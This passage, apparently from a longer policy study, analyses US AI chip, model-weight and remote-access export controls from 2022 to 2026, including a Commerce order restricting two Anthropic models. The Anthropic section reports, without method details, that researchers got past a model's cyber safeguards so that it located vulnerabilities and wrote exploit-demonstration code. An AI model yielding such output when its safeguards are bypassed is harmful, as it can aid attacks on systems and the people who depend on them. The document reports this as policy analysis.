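The operator also had to vet everyone with unescorted access. Former employees of an embargoed country's government, army or intelligence service were ineligible, and people who had worked for companies based in such a country needed further checks. These conditions were demanding for a commercial data center, but security researchers doubt that measures at this level would stop the most capable intelligence services.

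The conditions on buildings, cybersecurity and staff did not apply until 15 January 2026. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the new exceptions and authorisations took effect on publication so that companies could use them quickly. An approved company could therefore have received chips for months before it had to meet the conditions most relevant to protecting them. Until then, it only had to certify that it would meet those conditions in time.

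### How the parts supported each other

Controlling both chips and weights obstructed two routes to a frontier model, training one and obtaining one already trained. Without the controls on weights, an embargoed buyer that lacked the chips to train a model might have obtained one from a country that had enough. BIS justified the controls on weights by pointing out that a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

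The United States could also trade access to chips for better security. A company outside the allied group would otherwise have had little reason to admit American auditors or give BIS a list of its customers, but doing so could get it 320,000 H100s instead of a share of 49,900. Controlled chips were also the legal basis for US control over foreign-made weights, so losing control of the chips would have weakened control of the weights.

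Finally, the weights category restricted some renting of compute. If a cloud company helped a customer from outside the allied group to train a controlled model, BIS treated this as a warning sign that the weights would leave the country. BIS expected the cloud company to ask about the customer's plans, and either party might then need a licence. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* describes this as an attempt to close the rental loophole, which BIS had acknowledged in 2023.

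However, several of these protections depended on the same approval. A company that deceived BIS about its owners could obtain the chips and then rent them to the customers the rule was meant to exclude. BIS, a small agency, would also have had to read most of the reports and decide which sites to visit.

### An operator in a capped country

A hypothetical Polish cloud company wants 60,000 H100s for a data center near Warsaw, where it also hopes to host a controlled American model. Poland belongs to NATO and the EU, but the rule put it in the capped group.

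The chips total about 950 million TPP. Under the small-order exception, the company would need more than 35 years to buy them. An ordinary licence wouldn't be enough either, because the order is larger than Poland's whole cap. If the Polish government obtained a doubled cap, this order alone would use 60 per cent of it.

The company would therefore apply to become a national validated user. It would need to list its current and potential customers, describe any business with the Chinese government or army, and show how it would keep Chinese equipment out of its supply chain. The US and Polish governments would also have to reach an arrangement. Once approved, the company could hold about 60,000 H100s by mid-2025 and 100,000 by the end of the year. In return, it would report its chips and customers every six months and open its records to BIS, including during site visits.

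It would also have to explain how it could verify that the chips stayed in Poland. BIS suggested measuring how quickly they answered a signal from a secure server nearby. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a machine that replies within 5 milliseconds can't be more than 500 km away. This shows roughly where that machine is, but not whether the other 59,999 chips are with it.

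None of this would let the Polish company host the American model itself. Validated users could store controlled weights outside the allied countries only in a facility that a company from the allied group owned or operated. The Polish company could let the American developer run part of the site, if the developer met the security conditions and obtained any authorisation it needed to operate the chips. It could also connect its customers to a copy of the model in Germany, since the rule placed no new restrictions on access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send queries to a model. Or it could host an open-weight model, to which the storage restriction did not apply.

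An American cloud company with universal status could build the Warsaw data center instead. It would need the equivalent of about 860,000 H100s worldwide to put 60,000 there without exceeding the 7 per cent limit.

Suppose the Polish company got its chips, let the American developer run part of the site, and then started to cheat. The rule covered most of the obvious violations, but it often relied on the company to report them.

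| Violation | What should catch it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buying extra chips through subsidiaries as small orders | The annual limit applies to the ultimate parent | Ownership is easy to disguise |
| Selling 3,000 chips to a Chinese buyer | Stock reports, location checks, site visits | The company writes the reports and could claim that the chips had failed |
| Training a controlled model for a Chinese customer | Ban on such training, customer lists | The customer may use a front company |
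| Installing Chinese network equipment | Supply-chain rules | Suppliers may hide a component's origin |
| Stealing the American model's weights | Limits on data output, staff vetting | Most conditions start in January 2026 |
| Sending weights to an affiliate in Dubai | Licence requirement under 4E091 | No customs officer sees the file |

### Gaps in the design

The largest gap was probably the exemption for open weights. The exemption was reasonable, because a licence requirement can't recall a file that anyone may download. But it meant that an actor who only needed a model as good as the best open one could ignore the weights control. It also gave foreign developers some influence over the scope of American law. If a Chinese company published the weights of a model that matched the best closed American ones, the rule would no longer control those American models.

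Small orders left a second gap. In about ten weeks, a buyer with one year's allowance of 1,700 H100s could have done as much computing as DeepSeek used to train V3. Smugglers could also have collected 60,000 H100s within a year by setting up 36 seemingly unrelated companies, each with its own allowance. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping about 200 H100s or more, but for smaller shipments they could wait until 30 days after the export. Anthropic supported the rule but asked the government in April 2025 to lower the limit on small orders, partly because of smuggling.

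The rule's controls on renting chips mainly restricted the training of models above the 10^26 threshold, although Gibson Dunn described the rule as an attempt to close the rental loophole. A validated data center in a capped country could still rent chips to an ordinary Chinese company to train smaller models or run inference. BIS said it would prohibit renting for inference only if it imposed the same restriction on data centers in the United States. Because API access was also unrestricted, a Chinese developer could distill an American model on rented chips.

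4E091 also placed no security duty on a developer that kept its weights in the United States, since storing a file domestically is not an export. The rule waived the deemed-export requirement for permanent employees of companies from the allied group, so a Chinese engineer at a Californian developer could have worked with controlled weights without a licence. BIS designed the framework to control exports, and it did much less to prevent the theft of weights from the American companies that had trained them.

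### Objections and the drafters' replies

Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it came out, arguing that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports that several other prominent technology firms made similar complaints, while some AI companies supported the rule. Microsoft accepted security standards for data centers but objected to numerical caps, which it feared would drive customers in capped countries to Chinese suppliers.

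The drafters argued that most trade would continue, and BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) pointed to the exceptions for allies, supply chains and small orders. BIS also argued that fixing the caps for three years would make planning easier. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that the world's AI should run "on American rails", an outcome the companies thought the caps would prevent.

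The drafters were right in the short run, because Huawei could not meet demand inside China and so had few chips to offer Poland or Brazil. Over a longer period, the companies' argument was stronger. A buyer that expects to reach an American limit in 2027 has reason to start preparing its software for another supplier, even if that supplier can't yet deliver many chips.

The EU objected that the rule split its members into three groups. Ten of the 27 were in the allied group, 16 faced caps, and Cyprus was in the embargoed group because it was still on the US arms-embargo list. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič of the European Commission said on the day the rule was announced that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They wanted companies throughout the EU to be able to buy American chips without limits. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI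 Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), other allies also objected.

BIS had criteria for the allied group, but it did not publish a test that a government could pass to join. Gibson Dunn thought the capped countries all lacked the controls on advanced chips and computing power that the allied governments had adopted. Governments of capped countries could seek a higher cap, and their companies could apply for validated status. The diplomatic slight to countries such as Poland and Israel was also immediate, although many of them would not have reached the cap for some time.

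### Why the rule never took effect

The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, recorded 67 comments on the rule. Comments were due by 15 May, the day most of the requirements were due to start. On 13 May, BIS told companies in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the rule and later replace it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime. BIS now argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

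The rule had some legal effect before then. Its new exceptions were available from January 2025, and BIS started a public tally of chips licensed to each country, which it last updated that February. Some companies may also have changed their plans in anticipation of the rule, since Gibson Dunn advised clients in January to prepare for it. Any such effects would be hard to separate from those of the chip controls already in force, and would show only how companies reacted to the prospect of a layered regime.

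No company had to obtain a licence for model weights or pass an audit under the rule, and no country reached an enforced cap. Nobody therefore knows how many chips the caps would have kept from China, or whether the security conditions would have prevented a theft. The decision not to enforce the rule also removed its restrictions on renting chips, so Chinese companies remained free to train on advanced chips in foreign data centers. BIS issued guidance the same day on the possible consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models, but the guidance did not replace the rule's controls.

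## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS took eighteen months to replace the Diffusion Rule. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and binds companies while the agency is still collecting comments. It requires a licence for chips bound for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. The text uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order.

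The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale took this as a sign that government departments had disagreed about whether to issue it. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

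### Renting before the rule

Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this in May 2026 because some companies thought the requirement for foreign subsidiaries had lapsed along with the Diffusion Rule.

Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the exemption for renting out computing capacity to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. On this view, a company that rents out capacity exports nothing, because it sends its customer no hardware, software or technology. BIS qualified the position in May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS began to treat training models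 for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military use. BIS did not require a licence for all such work.

BIS's announcement gives no figure for how much computing power Chinese companies were renting, and the other evidence is indirect. Southeast Asia's chip imports surged, which suggests renting there, but some of those chips served local customers and smugglers probably sent others on to China. Import figures therefore overstate renting in the region, and they exclude any renting elsewhere. Tencent's president complained about the rule, which suggests that large companies depended on rented chips, though such complaints are weak evidence.

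### Counting to twelve million

A seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from listed countries. The list consists of Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as being from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

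An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold works out at

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The 758th H100 therefore triggers the requirement. So do five racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, which holds 72 chips per rack. The threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year as a small order. It is also low by the standard of May 2025, when BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. At up to 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw about half a megawatt, not counting the rest of their servers.

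A company using a single unlicensed provider could still train an efficient model like DeepSeek's V3 below the threshold, but could not practically train a frontier model. With 757 H100s, DeepSeek could have trained V3 in about five months instead of two. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on the same chips.

BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centers, so operators can't avoid the rule by spreading customers across them. Data centers are linked if they share resources and balance workloads as a single system, even if the connection is only digital. Suppose a cloud company in Singapore rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the company's suppliers need a licence. WilmerHale reads the total as including every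 customer from an embargoed country, so ten small tenants could together exceed the threshold.

BIS adds up the capacity that linked facilities provide, but apparently not the total that one customer rents from unrelated companies. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten providers would have 7,000, and no provider would exceed the threshold unless BIS decided that the developer's own network linked them. Ten scattered clusters would be poorly suited to one large training run but adequate for experiments and for serving users, which Alibaba's Justin Lin said took up most of his team's compute.

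### What sellers have to find out

The new rule keeps the usual knowledge standard and also requires an exporter to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone from an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before shipping.

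The questions go further than the data center's own customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from outside China that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Suppose an American server maker sells to a Malaysian data center, which rents capacity to a Singaporean start-up, which trains a model for a Chinese bank. The server maker may need a licence because of the bank, even though the two have no dealings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers the right to information about these indirect customers.

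These checks are not fully independent, because the exporter relies on the data center's records and the data center relies largely on what its customers disclose. A front company that hides its Chinese owner from the data center will usually hide it from the exporter too.

According to Jones Day, even when a shipment needs no licence, the supplier must warn the recipient that it will need one if it later provides more than the threshold to companies from embargoed countries. BIS treats such a change of use as a transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. The rule also covers American companies' foreign data centers. It covers foreign-made servers containing American chips too, because BIS does not apply its usual exemption for products with only a small share of controlled American content.

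BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. BIS has applied the same standard to direct sales of the H200 to China since January 2026. How much renting the rule prevents will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

### Services already running

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to companies from embargoed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. It is also unclear exactly which arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

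BIS claims that much of this renting was already illegal. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" from an embargoed country. BIS now says this phrase always covered a data center where such a company had remote use of more than half of the computing power, and that companies that violated the rule should report themselves.

The two tests catch different arrangements. A data center with 500 H100s that rents 400 to a Chinese company is below the new threshold but fails the older test as BIS now interprets it. A data center with 20,000 H100s that rents 5,000 to the same company passes the older test, because the company rents only 25 per cent of the chips, but needs a licence under the new one.

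Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and National Law Review mocks BIS for suddenly discovering a rule nobody had seen. The criticism is fair, given BIS's publications on cloud computing since 2009. An operator that applies for a licence now may also have to reveal conduct that BIS regards as a past violation, so it has a reason to end the service quietly instead.

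### The exception for recommender systems

An exporter needs no licence for computing power that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, if the exporter files a report with BIS. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products or content, for example in an online shop or video app. The exception does not cover anything designed or used to generate new content.

BIS made the exception because it believes recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception also spares Chinese retailers and social media companies some disruption. Its weakness is that the same chips can train a language model, and an observer outside the data center can't easily tell whether they are doing that or running a recommender system. BIS will depend on the report and on the operator noticing if a customer switches to another use.

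### Six destinations

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. About 40 countries were already subject to a licence requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary can add more. BIS will review these applications case by case too, considering how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates on enforcement.

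Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt from this licence if the supplier reports each month what it shipped, to whom, and the computing power of the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. The limit on renting to Chinese customers still applies to both.

The sixth destination is the United Arab Emirates, where Holland & Knight report a licence requirement with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. Advanced chips for the Emirates already needed a licence before November, so the exception may matter more than the requirement.

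BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion, not only companies. Washington may restrict these countries' exports to the United States, require more licences for their chips or lower their standing in the US export control system. Malaysia had already begun to act. Its trade minister announced in November that data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

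### Chinese designs in foreign factories

A company that can neither buy nor rent advanced chips might design its own and pay a foreign foundry to make them. Since January 2025, foundries and the firms that package finished chips have had to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-center chips. They could overcome the presumption by showing that BIS had approved the designer, that the designer met criteria for authorised status, or, in some cases, that the control did not cover the finished chip.

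National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new rule removes two of these options for designers from China and many other countries, including the five new destinations. These designers generally have to be approved or authorised themselves. A separate provision requires a licence to ship certain advanced chips anywhere if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. Foundries must check both where a designer works and where its parent company is headquartered.

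The change also affects some US partners. Holland & Knight warn that designers with headquarters in Israel can't qualify as authorised and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### Objections and the comment period

Comments are due by 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services, but companies have to comply in the meantime. The law firm Morrison Foerster identifies the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as the main points for companies to challenge. Much of the early published criticism comes from such firms, whose clients would bear the costs.

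The most serious objection is that BIS may lack the authority for this rule. Its governing statute covers exports of goods, software and technology, and renting out a chip that never moves is hard to fit into any of these. BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS had thought it needed new legislation. The requirement for exporters is easier to defend, because a seller still ships a physical chip and BIS only asks what the buyer will do with it. The requirement that existing data centers get permission to continue a service is the most open to legal challenge.

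Lawyers were still working out the rule's scope on 1 December, when Holland & Knight and Jones Day published guides to it. President Trump has also suggested restricting the data centers that American companies run abroad, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer said it was unclear what policy might follow.

### Fewer inputs, more control over one

When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it removed the only US export control written specifically for model weights. It also ended the country caps and the programme under which data centers accepted security conditions in return for chips. It kept the worldwide reach of US law over foreign-made chips and a licence exception for manufacturing.

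| | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Remote-access rule (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales outside embargoed countries | Licence worldwide, with national caps and exceptions | Licence for some countries, and for certain data centers anywhere |
| Renting to Chinese companies | Restricted mainly for training above 10^26 operations | Licence above 12 million TPP, for training or inference |
| Weights of closed models | Licence above 10^26 operations | No control |
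| Security of foreign data centers | Buildings, networks and staff | Customer checks only |

On paper, US policy now covered fewer inputs but restricted compute more. The government gave up little in practice, because it had never enforced the controls it removed. Chinese companies faced more obstacles in December 2026 than in October, because they now had trouble renting the chips they could not buy.

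The government could have built broader controls. A foreign operator that wants American chips now has to investigate its customers, but it no longer has to guard its server rooms, vet its staff or limit how fast data can leave. Developers face no general licence requirement when they send the weights of a closed frontier model abroad, though Washington restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models by a separate order in June 2026. The new rule makes renting harder but does not affect copying. In the invented example of three routes, halving the chance of success by renting helped only until copying became the best route.

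Chinese companies can also still rent chips inside the United States. The rule doesn't cover this because, as National Law Review points out, a chip in a Texas data center has never been exported. In January 2025 BIS said it would prohibit renting for inference abroad only if it did the same at home, but it has now restricted renting abroad but not at home. The chips will do the same work for the customer in Texas as in Johor, although American authorities can inspect a data center in Texas more easily.

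## US controls on engineers, staff and users

The remote-access rule depends on where a customer company has its headquarters, while two other US measures depended on the legal status of individual people. In October 2022 BIS restricted what Americans could do for advanced chip factories in China. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Both measures combined controls on people and technology, but they differed greatly in how many people they affected and how easily a company could identify those people.

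### Engineers and machines

A chip factory depends on the manufacturers of its machines long after the purchase. Their engineers install the machines, replace worn parts and correct faults. eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel* explains that the machines need to run around the clock, so any downtime reduces production.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that first restricted AI chips, also required "U.S. persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain chips in China. The term covers American companies, US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone in the United States. Support includes delivering equipment, arranging deliveries and servicing machines. The restriction applied to factories making processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, or the denser kinds of memory chips.

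This helped the equipment controls in two ways. It could affect machines that factories already had, since they still need servicing and a sales ban doesn't cover them. It could also affect foreign machines that fall outside US export law. Gibson Dunn (2022) lists the new licence requirement as covering support for foreign items, so an American engineer might need permission to work on a Japanese machine that its maker could export freely.

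An invented example shows why the two controls are complementary. A factory has 100 machines that each run 90 per cent of the time. A ban on new machines stops it from growing but doesn't reduce its output. If the service engineers leave and each machine runs only 70 per cent of the time, output falls by 22 per cent. Without the ban, the factory could make up that loss by buying 29 more machines, but with both controls it has to learn to maintain the machines itself.

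BIS gave companies little time to comply. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the equipment controls took effect on 7 October, the restriction on US persons on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that, within a week of the announcement, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory, China's most advanced memory chip maker, or were preparing to.

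ASML reacted just as fast, and by 13 October it had told its employees in the United States to stop serving customers in China, according to TechCentral's *ASML tells US employees to stop working with customers in China* (2022). The instruction covered all Chinese customers because ASML was still working out which factories the rule applied to, so the rule briefly restricted more work than BIS had intended.

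S&P Global (2022) reports that Applied Materials expected the new regulations to cut its sales for the quarter by about $400 million, or roughly 6 per cent. That estimate includes lost equipment sales, so the cost of withdrawing engineers was smaller. ASML expected little direct effect on its shipments for the following year, since its Dutch engineers weren't US persons.

BIS narrowed the restriction in October 2023. It exempted people working for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless Chinese owners controlled the company. By then Japan and the Netherlands had adopted their own equipment controls. The restriction on individuals now mattered most for Americans who worked directly for Chinese companies, and they could escape it by giving up their US citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been a US citizen, but the company's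 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese.

### Chinese production after the withdrawal

The withdrawal of American engineers did not stop advanced chip production in China. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well within the range the rule covered. Yangtze Memory also kept making memory chips, and early in 2025 the research firm TechInsights found a denser generation of them on sale.

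Chinese factories also kept buying foreign machines. In October 2025, a House of Representatives committee on China accused ASML, Tokyo Electron and the three American toolmakers of having "fueled semiconductor manufacturing in China" (Pietsch, 2025, *Applied Materials, ASML Fueled China Chip-making, Lawmakers Say*). The committee put the five companies' 2024 sales to China at $38 billion, about two-thirds more than in 2022. Most of these sales were legal because the equipment controls left out many machines and factories.

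The rule may still have reduced output. A shortage of experienced service engineers could partly explain SMIC's low yield of working chips. But the equipment controls began only five days before the restriction on US persons, and in December 2022 BIS added Yangtze Memory to its list of companies that need a licence for almost any American product, so the effect of losing engineers can't be determined from production figures alone.

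### What former ASML engineers took with them

ASML's most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch government has never let the company ship one to China. In December 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. Some of those engineers were born in China, had recently retired from ASML and worked under false names.

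The equipment ban had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, but it could not control what the company's engineers knew. The US-persons rule did little to help, because Chinese citizens who had worked for ASML in the Netherlands were usually not US persons. ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but a Dutch company has trouble enforcing them against someone living in Shenzhen under another name. Only an exit ban could have kept such people from leaving.

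But know-how alone was not enough. According to Reuters, the prototype generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The team took parts from older ASML machines and struggled to match the optics that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

ASML took about eighteen years to get from a first prototype in 2001 to chips on the market in 2019. If the Shenzhen team needs only three to five years, the reasons will probably include its experienced recruits and the advantage of copying a design that is known to work. Until then, the ban on parts and machines still delays China. The case supports controlling equipment and know-how together, but it also shows that know-how is hard to control once the people who have it live under several governments.

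### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report.

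On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export either model to any destination or release it to any "foreign person", including one inside the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls the restriction the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

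Anthropic switched off both models for all users that night. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

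On 26 June Lutnick partly relented on Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

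A third letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports 18 days from the first letter to the last. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

The order applied to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither shows that an engineer working in Seattle is Canadian.

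The developer often doesn't deal with the user at all. Mondaq (2026) points out that other companies build models into their own software, and that automated agents may send requests without anyone choosing the model. For example, Anthropic could see that a request came from a bank's account but not which employee started it.

A quick nationality check with a small error rate would not have been enough. If 10 million foreigners tried to use the models and the check stopped 99 per cent of them, 100,000 would still get through, and each person's access might count as an unlicensed export. Applying for licences was hardly more practical. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* notes that the licences would have had to cover every affected foreign user.

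The letter of 26 June avoided this difficulty by approving organisations. Anthropic then only had to check which organisation an account belonged to, whatever the nationality of that organisation's employees. This approach wouldn't work for the general public, who use Fable 5 through personal accounts.

### The government's reasons for haste

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises the administration's side of the dispute as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had shown that the safeguards could fail. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and Anthropic refused. Sacks considered the weakness serious enough to give users a working cyber weapon, and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

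The government had few other tools. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a process for officials to examine the most advanced models before release, but ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that it was voluntary. A general regulation would have taken months, while a way to bypass safeguards can spread online in hours. The possible harms were also unequal, because Anthropic could turn a model back on later but nobody could undo a successful attack on a hospital or power grid.

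Anthropic disputed that the weakness was serious. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. If this is right, the order blocked one way to find these vulnerabilities but left equally good ones available, including at least one from a Chinese company. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the weakness, and its tests covered only the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so they could not show what a determined attacker might have obtained from Fable 5 with the same method.

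Nationality was also a poor way to identify dangerous users. The bypass would have worked just as well for an American criminal, and if Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, every US citizen could have kept using the model. Because Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, the order became a recall, which addressed misuse more fully than the order as written would have.

The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that it says blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. But American allies lost access to a model they used for cyber defence, and companies that had built products on Fable 5 had no warning. There is no public evidence that the order prevented an attack.

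### An uncertain legal basis

BIS had often sent is-informed letters to chip and equipment suppliers before it sent Anthropic one that covered nearly everyone in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the earlier letters usually dealt with sales to particular Chinese customers, and that BIS often followed them with public restrictions.

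The Commerce Department relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for citing that risk, but found no precedent for using the second provision to restrict foreigners of every nationality. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the statute requires for emerging technologies.

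A more basic question was whether using a model counts as exporting it. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, but a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers. Sending the weights abroad would fit the law better, but ordinary users never receive them. The government had also declined to enforce 4E091, the control written for weights.

Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code even though programmers can reconstruct source code from it with enough work. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce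 would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, confirms that the company dropped the case after access returned, so no court ruled on the order. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again, and Lutnick expressly reserved the right to change the restrictions in his second letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control based on technical criteria, so that every developer would know which abilities concern the government.

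### Few people or nearly everyone

The two measures defined the people they covered in almost opposite ways, but both could apply to the same person. For example, a Chinese citizen on a work visa in California is a US person under the 2022 rule because she is in the United States, and was a foreign person under the 2026 order because she is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident.

| | US-persons rule, 2022 | Order to Anthropic, 2026 |
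|---|---|---|
| People restricted | US citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States | Nearly everyone except US citizens and permanent residents |
| Activity needing a licence | Supporting advanced chip production in China | Using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| Who had to identify them | Mainly employers | A developer with a vast number of users |
| Notice | Five days | None |
| Immediate effect | Toolmakers withdrew engineers | Anthropic shut off both models for all users |
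| Duration | Still in force, but narrower since 2023 | 18 days |

The earlier rule relied on a small group of engineers whose skills were hard to replace, so withdrawing a few hundred of them can affect factories worth billions of dollars. Their employers knew who they were because American companies must check that each worker has a right to work in the country. Most users of Fable 5 had no rare skill, and removing any one of them achieved almost nothing. The order could protect against misuse only if it kept out nearly every dangerous user, and Anthropic knew far too little about its users to do that.

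### The cost of excluding foreign researchers

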